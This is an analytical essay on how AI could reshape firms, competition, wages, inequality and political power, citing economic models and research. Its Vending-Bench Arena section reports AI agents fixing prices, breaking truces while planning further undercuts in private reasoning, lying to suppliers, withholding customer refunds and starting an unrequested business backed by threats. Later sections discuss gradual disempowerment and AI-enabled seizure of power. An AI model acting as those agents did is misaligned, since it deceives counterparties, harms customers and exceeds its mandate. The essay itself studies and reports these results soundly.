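If any company can copy skilled workers, having good staff is no longer much of an advantage. Dwarkesh expects intellectual property and data to matter more. General Motors might get engineers as good as Tesla's, for example, but it would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving used to train it.

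### The case for larger firms

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI will concentrate decisions and ownership. Their model compares two ways of owning a business such as a chain of N cafés. Local managers who own their cafés have a good reason to improve them, because they would keep some of the benefit even if they fell out with headquarters. If headquarters owns all the cafés, the managers have less reason to try, but better coordination can make their efforts more valuable. When the managers are all alike, central ownership is sure to create more value if

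λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a little extra effort, and K is the number of cafés from which headquarters can process information. α is the value of a manager's effort without headquarters, as a fraction of its value with headquarters.

In a chain of 100 cafés with an α of 0.2, if headquarters can process information from only 25 cafés, the model guarantees that central ownership is better once coordination makes effort about 4.8 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters process information from all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough. Central ownership could still be better below these thresholds.

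All of this assumes that managers can pass their local knowledge to headquarters. If they can't, local ownership works better in the model, as Hayek's argument would suggest. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to turn more of this knowledge into data and let headquarters process more of it. In a fully automated chain, the case for central ownership would be even stronger, because an AI manager shouldn't need to own its café to work hard.

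An older example of this kind of centralisation is Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters used software in the 1980s to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40% today. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow larger, mainly in sales rather than employees. These trends fit the prediction, but they began long before AI agents, and some of the growth came from investors buying up small businesses and combining them.

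### The case for smaller firms

AI could also give local businesses knowledge that is now held centrally. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a franchise's headquarters often has expertise in marketing and supply chains, while its local branches follow a manual. If AI gave an independent restaurant the same expertise, the owner would have less reason to join a chain. Small businesses would need access to good AI for this to happen, so Goldfarb stresses the importance of competition between developers and of openly available models.

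Both sides cite Sam Altman's prediction that one person will be able to run a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see it as a sign of concentration, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally mean radical decentralisation. Such a company would be large by value but tiny by number of employees. Counting employees can't measure the size of a fully automated firm, so it is better to use Coase's measure, which is how many transactions the firm organises internally rather than leaving to the market.

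By that measure, AI could make firms smaller. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could make markets much cheaper to use by taking over tasks such as finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that suppliers keep to them. A company that now employs its own designers because good freelancers are hard to find could have an agent choose the best designer for each job. Agents could also negotiate with hundreds of suppliers at once, for months, without taking up employees' time.

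Cheap agents would also create new problems. Employers already receive large numbers of job applications written with AI, and Shahidi and colleagues warn that AI also makes applications, proposals and reviews more alike, so the good ones are harder to find. Sellers might hide their true prices in ways that confuse agents. If agents bargain better with more computing power, a buyer and a seller could both pay for expensive agents and reach the same deal as two cheap ones would have.

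### What would decide between them

In a footnote, Coase observed that most inventions change both the cost of organising a firm and the cost of using markets. The telephone, for example, would make firms smaller if it lowered the cost of using markets by more than the cost of organising. If AI lowers both costs, its effect on firms' size depends on which falls further. Suppose managing a piece of work internally costs a company $100, while finding and supervising an outside supplier costs $130. If AI halves both costs, the company should still do the work itself, but if AI lowers the internal cost to $50 and the market cost to $30, it should buy from the supplier.

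Whether large firms or markets have the advantage will probably depend on the industry. AI copies inside one company can share everything they know, while separate companies have to protect their secrets and watch for cheating. Large firms should therefore keep an advantage in work such as designing a new computer chip, which involves a lot of confidential information and is hard to specify in a contract. Markets should do better when a buyer can easily describe and check the product, as with packaging or routine translation.

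Policy will matter too. Markets become easier to use if companies can reliably find out who is behind an agent and whether it has kept its promises. Large firms gain if only a few of them can use the best models. A sales tax can also encourage firms to make things themselves, because it applies only when they buy from another firm.

Some decisions will have to stay local because signals take time to travel. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a rover on Mars, which has to act without waiting for Earth because a message and its reply take at least four minutes. Such delays limit how far a company can centralise its decisions, but one company could still own thousands of machines that each act on their own.

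Dwarkesh expects AI firms to become much larger than today's companies, but he doesn't think one of them must take over the whole economy. A company needs some measure of success from outside its own plans, and markets provide this through profits and losses. A firm that made everything would have no outside price to compare with the cost of its own steel, so it could waste a lot of steel without finding out.

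## Competition and collusion between AI-run firms

Market prices are a useful check on a firm only if its rivals are competing with it. If AI-run firms learn to keep prices high together, each can report healthy profits while its customers overpay. Firms don't always need an agreement to do this, since they can also keep prices high by watching one another, and software can watch prices more closely than people can.

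### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Suppose a town has two petrol stations and both charge a high price. Either could undercut the other and take most of the customers, but it may not, because the other would cut its own price in response and both would then earn less for a long time. Economists call this tacit collusion because the stations keep prices high without any agreement. It lasts only if the later losses from undercutting outweigh the immediate gain.

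Let C be a station's profit per period while both keep prices high, D its profit in the period when it cheats, and N its profit when the two compete normally. The weight it puts on the next period's profit, compared with this period's, is δ, a number between 0 and 1. If cheating once would end the high prices for good, it earns D now and N in every later period. Keeping the price high is at least as profitable if

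C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

With C = 10, D = 18 and N = 4, the threshold is 8/14, or about 0.57. A station that values the next period's profit at more than 57% of this period's does better by not cheating.

The more often prices change, the closer δ is to 1. A firm that values a dollar next year at 90 cents today has a δ of 0.9 if prices change once a year. If they change daily, its δ is about 0.9997 (0.9 to the power 1/365), because a dollar tomorrow is worth almost as much as a dollar today. A firm that cheats then gains one day of extra sales, instead of a year's, before its rivals respond.

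This matters most when there are many sellers. If n sellers offer identical products, a cheat briefly takes the whole market, so D = nC. Competition drives N to zero, so the threshold becomes 1 − 1/n. With annual price changes, collusion could last among at most 10 such sellers, but with daily changes it could last among more than 3,000. Tacit collusion among 3,000 shops is implausible, so other obstacles must matter more at that speed. For example, sellers may give secret discounts, or rivals may mistake a fall in demand for cheating and start a price war.

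Rivals also have to arrive at a high price in the first place, and the condition doesn't explain how they would. People usually find this hard without talking to each other.

### Experiments with pricing software

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs could do it. They put two programs in charge of competing firms in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each kept a table of estimates of the long-run profit from charging each of 15 prices, given what both firms had charged in the previous round. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried one at random, less and less often as time went on. After each round it updated the estimate:

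Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s stands for the previous round's prices, p is the price the program chose and π is the profit it earned. The last term is the best long-run profit the program predicts from the new situation, s′, and α sets how far one result can change the estimate. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to collude.

Prices settled well above the competitive level, and the programs typically gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its own price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. The programs had therefore learned to punish cheating, which makes it unlikely that prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn how to compete.

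This learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would take centuries at one price change a day. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program might meet a rival unlike any it had trained against.

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. In each of 300 rounds, an agent received recent prices, sales and profits, plus its own notes from earlier rounds, then chose a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents again couldn't communicate, and their prices again rose above the competitive level.

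Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions made a big difference to prices. One version encouraged the agents to explore and reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Agents given this version set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. Agents given the other version wrote more in their notes about avoiding price wars. A shop owner could choose either version without intending to fix prices.

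Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret because firms rarely disclose how they set prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations and used abrupt changes in how stations adjusted prices to infer which had adopted pricing software. Stations without a local competitor didn't earn higher margins after adopting it. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both had adopted it. One would expect this pattern if the software had weakened competition, but the researchers couldn't inspect the programs to see how.

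### Vending-Bench Arena

In these experiments an agent could only set a price, but an agent running a whole firm can also write to its competitors. Andon Labs tests this in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of its vending-machine benchmark in which several agents run machines at the same location for a simulated year. The agents can trade with and email each other, but each is scored on its own bank balance.

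In July 2026 the competitors were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent knew that its rivals were AIs but saw only human pseudonyms, according to TechFeed. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 had set its record of $11,182 when playing alone.

GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the simulation's first price-fixing deal, suggesting that none of the agents sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle. The drinks cost them $1.50 each. Once the others had agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so Opus 5 matched the new price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the simulation's management to punish Opus 5, the Russian business magazine Inc. reports.

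Cheating was profitable here because the response was so mild. The collusion condition assumes that cheating once ends the high prices, but Opus 5 gave up only a cent per bottle. If three machines would otherwise share the sales equally, it would take about four months of selling at a cent less per bottle to wipe out what a cheating machine gains by taking every sale for one day.

Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1. Opus 5 abandoned one deal with Kimi K3 and didn't mention this for a week, while Kimi K3 kept to the agreed price and both of its rivals undercut it. Another time, Opus 5 offered to end a price war while planning in its private reasoning to cut prices further on the most profitable products. It also started a wholesale business without being asked to, offering rivals a discount if they followed its retail prices and threatening a price war if they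 refused.

Customers also fared badly. Over six games, Opus 5 refunded $8.54 and GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655, according to TechRepublic. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring complaints would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. The difference in refunds was only about $108 a game, and GPT-5.6 Sol won despite refunding more.

### How conduct varies between models

Price-fixing was less common in the next round of tests. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of those three models colluded in four Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games.

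But all three lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. Its existing supplier had refused to sell at that price, but the new one matched it. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous supplier's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose.

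The table lists models roughly in order of release. The balances are averages from playing alone, and the price-fixing column covers the Arena.

| Model | Average balance | Price-fixing | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Never accepted an offer | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below $10,937 | Accepted offers | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below $10,937 | Started every cartel in its games | Yes |
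| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor, then broke it | None reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None reported | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected it about thirty times | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | None | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | None | Yes |

(The $10,937 is the score of Claude Opus 4.7, which did better than both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.)

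More able models don't consistently behave better or worse than less able ones. GPT-6 Astra made the most money and never lied, while Fable 5 started cartels and still finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. But GPT-6 Sol is the first GPT model that Andon Labs has seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Anyone who puts a model in charge of a firm should therefore test each new version, even if the last one behaved well.

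Some of the differences could be due to chance. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes a separate set of business simulations in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Even if the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, though a larger share of its emails was also about coordinating.

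The reasons a model gives for refusing to collude may matter as much as how often it refuses, because a model that refuses only for fear of getting caught is a poor choice for a firm that nobody watches closely. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, cited ethics and integrity when it refused. Opus 4.8 usually seemed worried about punishment when it refused, according to Andon Labs. In other runs, it noticed that nothing in the rules forbade a deal, raised its drinks prices by about 34% and threatened a price war against anyone who charged less.

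### How much the simulation explains

Each agent was told it would be "judged solely" on its year-end bank balance. This instruction probably explains much of the refusal to pay refunds, since the agents had no stated reason to care about customers. It can't explain why GPT-5.5 refused every cartel while Fable 5 started several, because both had the same goal. The emphasis on profit is also fairly realistic, since an owner could easily give a real firm's agent a similar instruction.

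Complaints had no effect in the July games. Every message to management received the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon". Opus 5's reasoning about refunds suggests that this mattered a lot. A real customer could dispute the card payment or leave a bad review. Real penalties would probably reduce the most blatant misconduct, but they would do less to deter a firm from inventing a supplier quote, which the supplier usually cannot check.

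The main reason to doubt these results is that the models often knew they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model that cheats in a simulation may not cheat in a real business, and the Claude models that ran real shops were more often too generous than too ruthless. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that people can tell a game from reality, but nobody has established that AI models reliably can. That is a good reason to take the results seriously, but they still don't show how often a real firm's agent would lie.

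Awareness of the simulation doesn't fully explain Fable 5's behavior, because the model refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the misconduct that does the most harm, but one refusal isn't enough to establish this.

Anthropic's tests had found that Opus 5 was deceptive less often than its other recent models. Both results can be right, because Anthropic used a standard auditing environment that didn't combine rivals, a profit target and weak supervision as the Arena did. Andon Labs sells evaluations to AI companies, so it also has a commercial interest in finding problems that standard tests miss.

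### What competition law has to prove

Charging the same high price as a rival is not illegal in itself. In the United States, the Sherman Act requires proof of a contract, combination or conspiracy. European Union law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a full agreement, but a firm may still respond to its rivals' prices. Prosecutors therefore look for messages, meetings or behaviour that would make no commercial sense without an agreement.

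If the firms in the Arena were real, their emails would be strong evidence of collusion. Firms that agree to a price floor or divide products among themselves are normally breaking the law, even if one of them cheats a minute later. Opus 5 once rejected a price floor because it might violate the Sherman Act, but it proposed similar deals at other times. If a firm keeps the logs of its AI agent's reasoning, they could also give investigators a record of intent, which human cartels try hard not to leave. A separate question is whether an owner who knew nothing of the emails would be liable for them.

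Existing law can also deal with software that carries out a human agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty in the United States to agreeing with competitors to use software that coordinated their prices. Cases are harder when rivals use the same supplier of pricing software. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords had shared private data with its rent-setting program instead of competing. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage accepted limits on its use of such data.

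These rules largely don't cover programs like those in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, which exchange no messages, share no supplier and learn separately that price cuts lead to retaliation. Customers pay almost as much as they would to a cartel, but there is no agreement to prove. Two firms that happened to use the same language model could also keep prices high without an agreement, because each copy might correctly predict how the other would reason.

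The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain kinds of pricing program. A ban on high prices would work less well because a court would have to decide what the competitive price was and order firms to ignore their rivals. Investigators can feed a program invented price cuts and see whether it punishes them, which they can't do with a human manager's past decision. This should work well for a fixed program, but a language model is harder to test because its response may depend on its notes, small changes in its instructions or signs that it is being tested.

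### When many firms react at once

AI-run firms could also cause trouble by responding to the same event in the same way, even without intending to collude. An example from financial markets is the crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell to about 9% below its opening level, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a cent.

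*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by staff of the two main American market regulators, traced the worst of that day's market fall to an automated order to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software trades within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

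A five-second pause in futures trading gave other buyers time to return, and prices began to recover. Researchers still disagree about how much the large sale contributed to the crash, and American prosecutors later charged a British trader with contributing to it by placing orders he intended to cancel. The market could fall without any of the programs malfunctioning, because each followed a rule that worked on an ordinary day but not in these conditions.

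Simple pricing rules can interact to push prices far higher than any seller intended. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers asking more than $1 million for a book about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each time both rules ran, the prices rose by about 27%, until the book reached $23.7 million. A person would have noticed much sooner, but the sellers had apparently left the software to run unattended.

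AI agents are much less likely to ask $23 million for a book, but they may be more likely to all do the same thing at once. Suppose 1,000 shops each order a week's worth of coffee every Monday, and all their agents run on the same model. A report of a poor harvest leads every agent to add two weeks of reserve stock, so the wholesaler receives three times its usual orders on the same morning. The wholesaler runs out, and the agents take the shortage as confirmation that they should order more. Human managers panic too, but their orders would be more spread out, because some would miss the news, disagree with it or wait a few days.

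Stock exchanges now pause trading automatically after sudden falls, but most other markets don't. A wholesaler could limit how much each customer may order in a week, which would slow the rush without anyone having to predict its cause. Shops could also use different models, but this helps only if the models respond differently to the same news.

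## Income, ownership and political power

In the United States, workers have received around 60% of national income for more than a century (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment*). If AI did all the work, most of that share would go to whoever owned the machines. People would also lose the influence over employers and governments that comes from their work being needed.

### What sets wages when AI can do the same work

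If the computing power to do an hour of a person's work costs $2, an employer has little reason to pay a person much more than $2 for the same work. Pay could stay higher if customers prefer a person, as they might for live music, or if the law requires one, as it might for a judge.

The limit depends on the price of computing power, so wages hold up better when chips are expensive. In the earlier comparison of human and AI specialists, a person who cost $200,000 a year would have to accept about half that to compete with an AI copy, but could keep the full amount if the rent for chips tripled.

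Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where this leads in the long run. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. The economy can't keep growing without more of what he calls bottleneck work, such as producing energy. It can grow without more supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human. Pay for any skill then obeys

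W ≤ A × C

where C is the computing power it takes to replicate the most demanding work that people with that skill do, and A is the value of what one more unit of computing power produces.

Supplementary work that only people do pays less than this limit, because otherwise firms would automate it. A job could therefore survive because it pays too little to be worth automating.

Output grows with computing power in this model but pay does not, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. It can't exceed

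H / (H + Q)

where H is the computing power it would take to replicate everyone's work and Q is the computing power of all the machines. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations a second for the economy's computers today and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. Taking the lower figure for eight billion people, H is about 80,000 times today's Q. If Q doubled every year, it would take about 23 years for the limit on labour's share to fall to 1%. It could happen much sooner if AI can do a job with far less computing power than a brain uses.

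Restrepo also concludes that total pay would be at least as high as before AI. If it were lower, workers could set up a zone without AI and keep producing what they did before. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone needs scarce land or energy, because it would have to compete with AI firms for them. Some workers can also lose a lot even if total pay doesn't fall. If computing power is already plentiful when AI learns to do the last task that only a particular group of workers could do, that group's pay drops suddenly.

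### The race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reaches gloomier results. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. Its model ranks tasks by how much computing power they require, and automation starts with those that require the least. Automation pushes wages down by taking work away from people, while investment pushes them up by providing more equipment for the tasks that still need people. Whether wages rise or fall depends on whether investment or automation proceeds faster.

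| Scenario | Tasks that AI takes over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All of them within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All of them within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many at once, leaving a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

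With Korinek and Suh's numbers, full automation leaves the wage at 0.5 units, nearly two-thirds below its starting level of about 1.4, while output goes on to grow by 18% a year.

The two papers reach different conclusions about total pay mainly because they assume different starting economies. In Restrepo's model, workers begin without any computing power, so they have no machines to lose. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers begin with a lot of equipment that is useless without them, and automation then lets it run on its own. This second starting point is closer to the real economy, so Restrepo's reassuring conclusion about total pay looks weaker than his claim about labour's share.

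The collapse isn't inevitable in Korinek and Suh's model. If enough hard tasks remain and automation is slow enough, wages rise forever. People could also reserve some jobs for humans, such as judge and priest, or slow automation down, which would raise wages but give up a growing share of output. Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. If minerals receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes that economic policy has to be adaptive because these scenarios differ.

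### Who would receive the income

Restrepo expects most income to go to the owners of computing power, but others could claim a large part of it. Whoever controls the scarcest input can charge the most. Korinek and Suh think chips could earn very high returns until there are enough of them, and then no more than any other equipment. The developers of AI models would keep large profits only if few rivals had models as good. Landowners would gain if energy or minerals ran short, though natural resources now receive only about 5% of world income, according to Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. (Patel is Dwarkesh, the podcaster who wrote about automated firms.)

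Much of the rest would go to shareholders, and few people own many shares. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About 42% of Americans own no shares. The poorer half of the population has about half its wealth in housing, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy.

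### Whether inequality would grow without limit

The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Workers can use only so many tools, so as the rich accumulated equipment, its returns fell and wages rose. Full automation would stop this from happening, since robots that need no workers stay useful however many there are.

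Small differences in returns would then lead to large differences in wealth. After fifty years, a fortune that grows by 20% a year would be more than eight times as large as one that started at the same size and grew by 15%. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning higher returns because they can invest in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would also fall behind. Many have grown quickly by combining imported equipment with cheap labour, but cheap labour would no longer be an advantage.

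*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) separates several questions that the argument runs together, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. *Dos Capital* (thezvi) criticizes people in these debates for often leaving their key assumptions unstated. Some of those assumptions strongly affect the conclusion. If a few essential tasks always needed people, as in one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, wages would not disappear. If equipment earned 40% a year but lost 30% of its value, its owner's fortune would grow by only 10%. Heirs can also waste a fortune, though Trammell and Patel expect rich families to use trusts to prevent this.

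Limitless growth in inequality is therefore much less certain than extreme inequality. Growth without limit requires some people to save more or earn more than others, generation after generation. But Trammell and Patel suggest that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income could settle at a level such as 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

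### Taxes, public funds and shared ownership

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steep, progressive, worldwide tax on capital. Its clearest drawback is slower growth, because an automated economy grows by reinvesting its income. The common objection that such taxes lower wages would be much weaker, though. Today, a tax that discourages investment lowers wages because workers end up with less equipment, but in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, the wage doesn't depend on the amount of equipment.

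The harder problem is that capital can leave. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor then reinvests all returns in the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. At a return of 100%, that takes about seven months. A country that attracted capital this fast could soon be too powerful for the others to punish.

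Land can't be moved abroad to avoid tax, but owners of land and other natural resources receive only 5% of income, so taxes on those resources can't raise more than that. Inheritance taxes probably discourage saving less than other capital taxes do, because people care less about their heirs' spending than about their own, but they would still need international agreement.

Automation is hard to tax directly. A flat tax on each robot would treat a machine that replaces a worker the same as one that makes a worker safer, and there is no sensible way to count software agents. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating how much of a product's value comes from people, AI, robots, data and other capital. Firms would pay a levy on the part from AI and robots, at a lower rate if they trained staff or created new jobs. Some of the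 money would go into a public wealth fund that pays every citizen a dividend, much as Alaska does with income from its minerals. Companies that receive major public grants or contracts would also give the fund 1–5% of their shares.

No government has tried this levy, and the estimates would be easy to dispute. If a product needs both a person and an AI, removing either one destroys all its value, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit. Firms would have a strong incentive to claim that their AI merely assists the staff. A fully automated firm would have no human contribution to separate out, so the levy would become an ordinary tax on capital, with the same risk that capital would move elsewhere.

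The wealth fund is the more useful half of the proposal, but it gives a lot of power to whoever runs it. Governments could instead give shares directly to citizens, or treat computing power as a public resource and distribute the returns, as Restrepo suggests. Someone who sold their shares would have no wage to fall back on, so Trammell and Patel raise the possibility of limiting how fast people may spend their capital. If people's political influence depends partly on their work, they should try to secure a share of ownership before full automation.

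### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve human interests, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these systems need them. A government that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to keep those workers healthy and educated.
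3. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves nothing when software can replace the strikers, and people without wages have less to spend.
4. Some existing incentives already reward harm, such as profits from addictive products, and AI would pursue these more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can lobby for laws that let them replace more.
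6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the ability to direct resources or events, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

Firms and armies that insist on human decisions lose to rivals that don't, so each step towards automation makes sense to whoever takes it. Redistribution doesn't fully solve the problem, because if people live on payments from the state, the state gains economic power over them just as it stops needing their taxes.

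The argument depends most on the third premise. Kulveit and colleagues support it with the example of rentier states, whose governments rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The pattern has exceptions. Norway has exported oil for about half a century and remains a democracy, though it was already one when it found the oil. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work and depend heavily on the state, yet politicians are often afraid to cut their benefits. But pensioners are a minority, and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves.

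People would also keep their legal rights. Losing a job would not reduce the weight of a person's vote, and shareholders could still dismiss a board. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive, partly because people can have power through their ability to do damage as well as through being needed. That would be a grim foundation for a democracy, since a government that feared damage from its citizens would have a strong reason to watch them closely.

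Kulveit and colleagues reply that people can keep formal control but lose real influence. For example, politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain what existing laws mean. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that AI delegates could help citizens by representing their interests in complicated negotiations. This would work only if the delegates were loyal to the people they represent.

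Relative disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues call it, in which people live well but have little say in decisions, seems more plausible than absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet basic needs. If output grew by 18% a year, the share of output needed to give everyone today's standard of living would halve about every four years. People would go hungry only if AI firms drove up the price of land and energy and governments did not stop them.

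The process might not be gradual either. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If wages collapsed within three years, as in Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, the public would almost certainly notice. Voters might then stop the process while the state still needed many of them. A slow decline hidden by rising living standards would be harder to resist.

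### Automated firms that trade with one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how this could happen among companies. In his stories, humanity dies out although no single person or AI is the cause. He calls the danger a robust agent-agnostic process, which continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. For example, replacing one ruthless company changes little if competition rewards the next one for behaving the same way.

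Kulveit and colleagues quote a version that Critch published with Stuart Russell in 2023. In it, firms automate to work faster, then prefer to deal with other automated firms because people slow deals down. Suppose an automated mine sells metal to a robot factory, which sells robots to a power company, which sells electricity to the mine. Once such a "production web" can supply everything it needs, its firms don't have to sell to people or employ them. The firms then lose no customers or workers if their factories pollute the air or use up the water.

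One objection is that firms have owners. An AI that served its shareholders could be as fast and efficient as one that didn't, and it could pay them dividends or stop polluting their air when they asked. This is a better objection than the more obvious one, that firms need customers and somebody must eventually consume what they produce, because a firm's customers can all be other firms.

Trade between automated firms is not in itself a sign of trouble. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, a fully automated economy would invest 56% of its output because people want to consume more later. Much of that economy would consist of human-owned firms selling equipment to one another.

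Critch's scenario requires the owners to lose control as well. Competition could cause this, because firms that reinvest everything grow faster than firms that pay generous dividends, and an owner who never takes money out has little occasion to check that they still can. It could also happen if a firm has no human owner at all. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control and dies out as a result. That seems too high given how many governments and owners would have to fail to act, though none of them would have to want the outcome.

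### Taking power on purpose

A small group could also use AI to seize power deliberately. Kulveit and colleagues explain that this has been difficult because even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse orders, overthrow the government or let others overthrow it. If AI does their jobs, the leader no longer needs their consent. AI surveillance could also stop a protest before it begins.

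A seizure of power has a different cause from gradual disempowerment and needs different protection. Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it, and long before the state stops employing people. A seizure requires someone who wants power and AI systems that obey that person, so aligning AI systems with a user's intentions increases the danger if the user is planning a coup.

Well-designed AI could make a coup harder. A system that refused unlawful orders could not be bribed or threatened as a person can, and it could report the attempt to a court or parliament. However, this protection would depend on how well control of the system was secured. A single secret change to a shared model would alter every copy, whereas a plotter has to win over thousands of soldiers and officials separately.

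The same problem exists on a smaller scale in businesses. If obedient software runs a firm, its owner can hide losses or bribe a regulator without needing employees to help.

### Evidence that the process is under way

Labour's share of income is the most obvious measure to watch. A small fall would be weak evidence that automation was responsible, since rising rents or less competition between firms could also cause it. A long fall well below the usual 60%, while output grew quickly, would be much stronger evidence. Wages for work that AI does equally well should also move towards the cost of the computing power needed to do it. If they stayed far above that cost for years, even after firms had had time to adjust, the wage models would be missing something important.

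Kulveit and colleagues suggest recording AI's share of national income separately from that of labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating, meaning that machines can build more machines without human labour. Measuring self-replication would give earlier warning than income figures, because the inequality argument depends on it.

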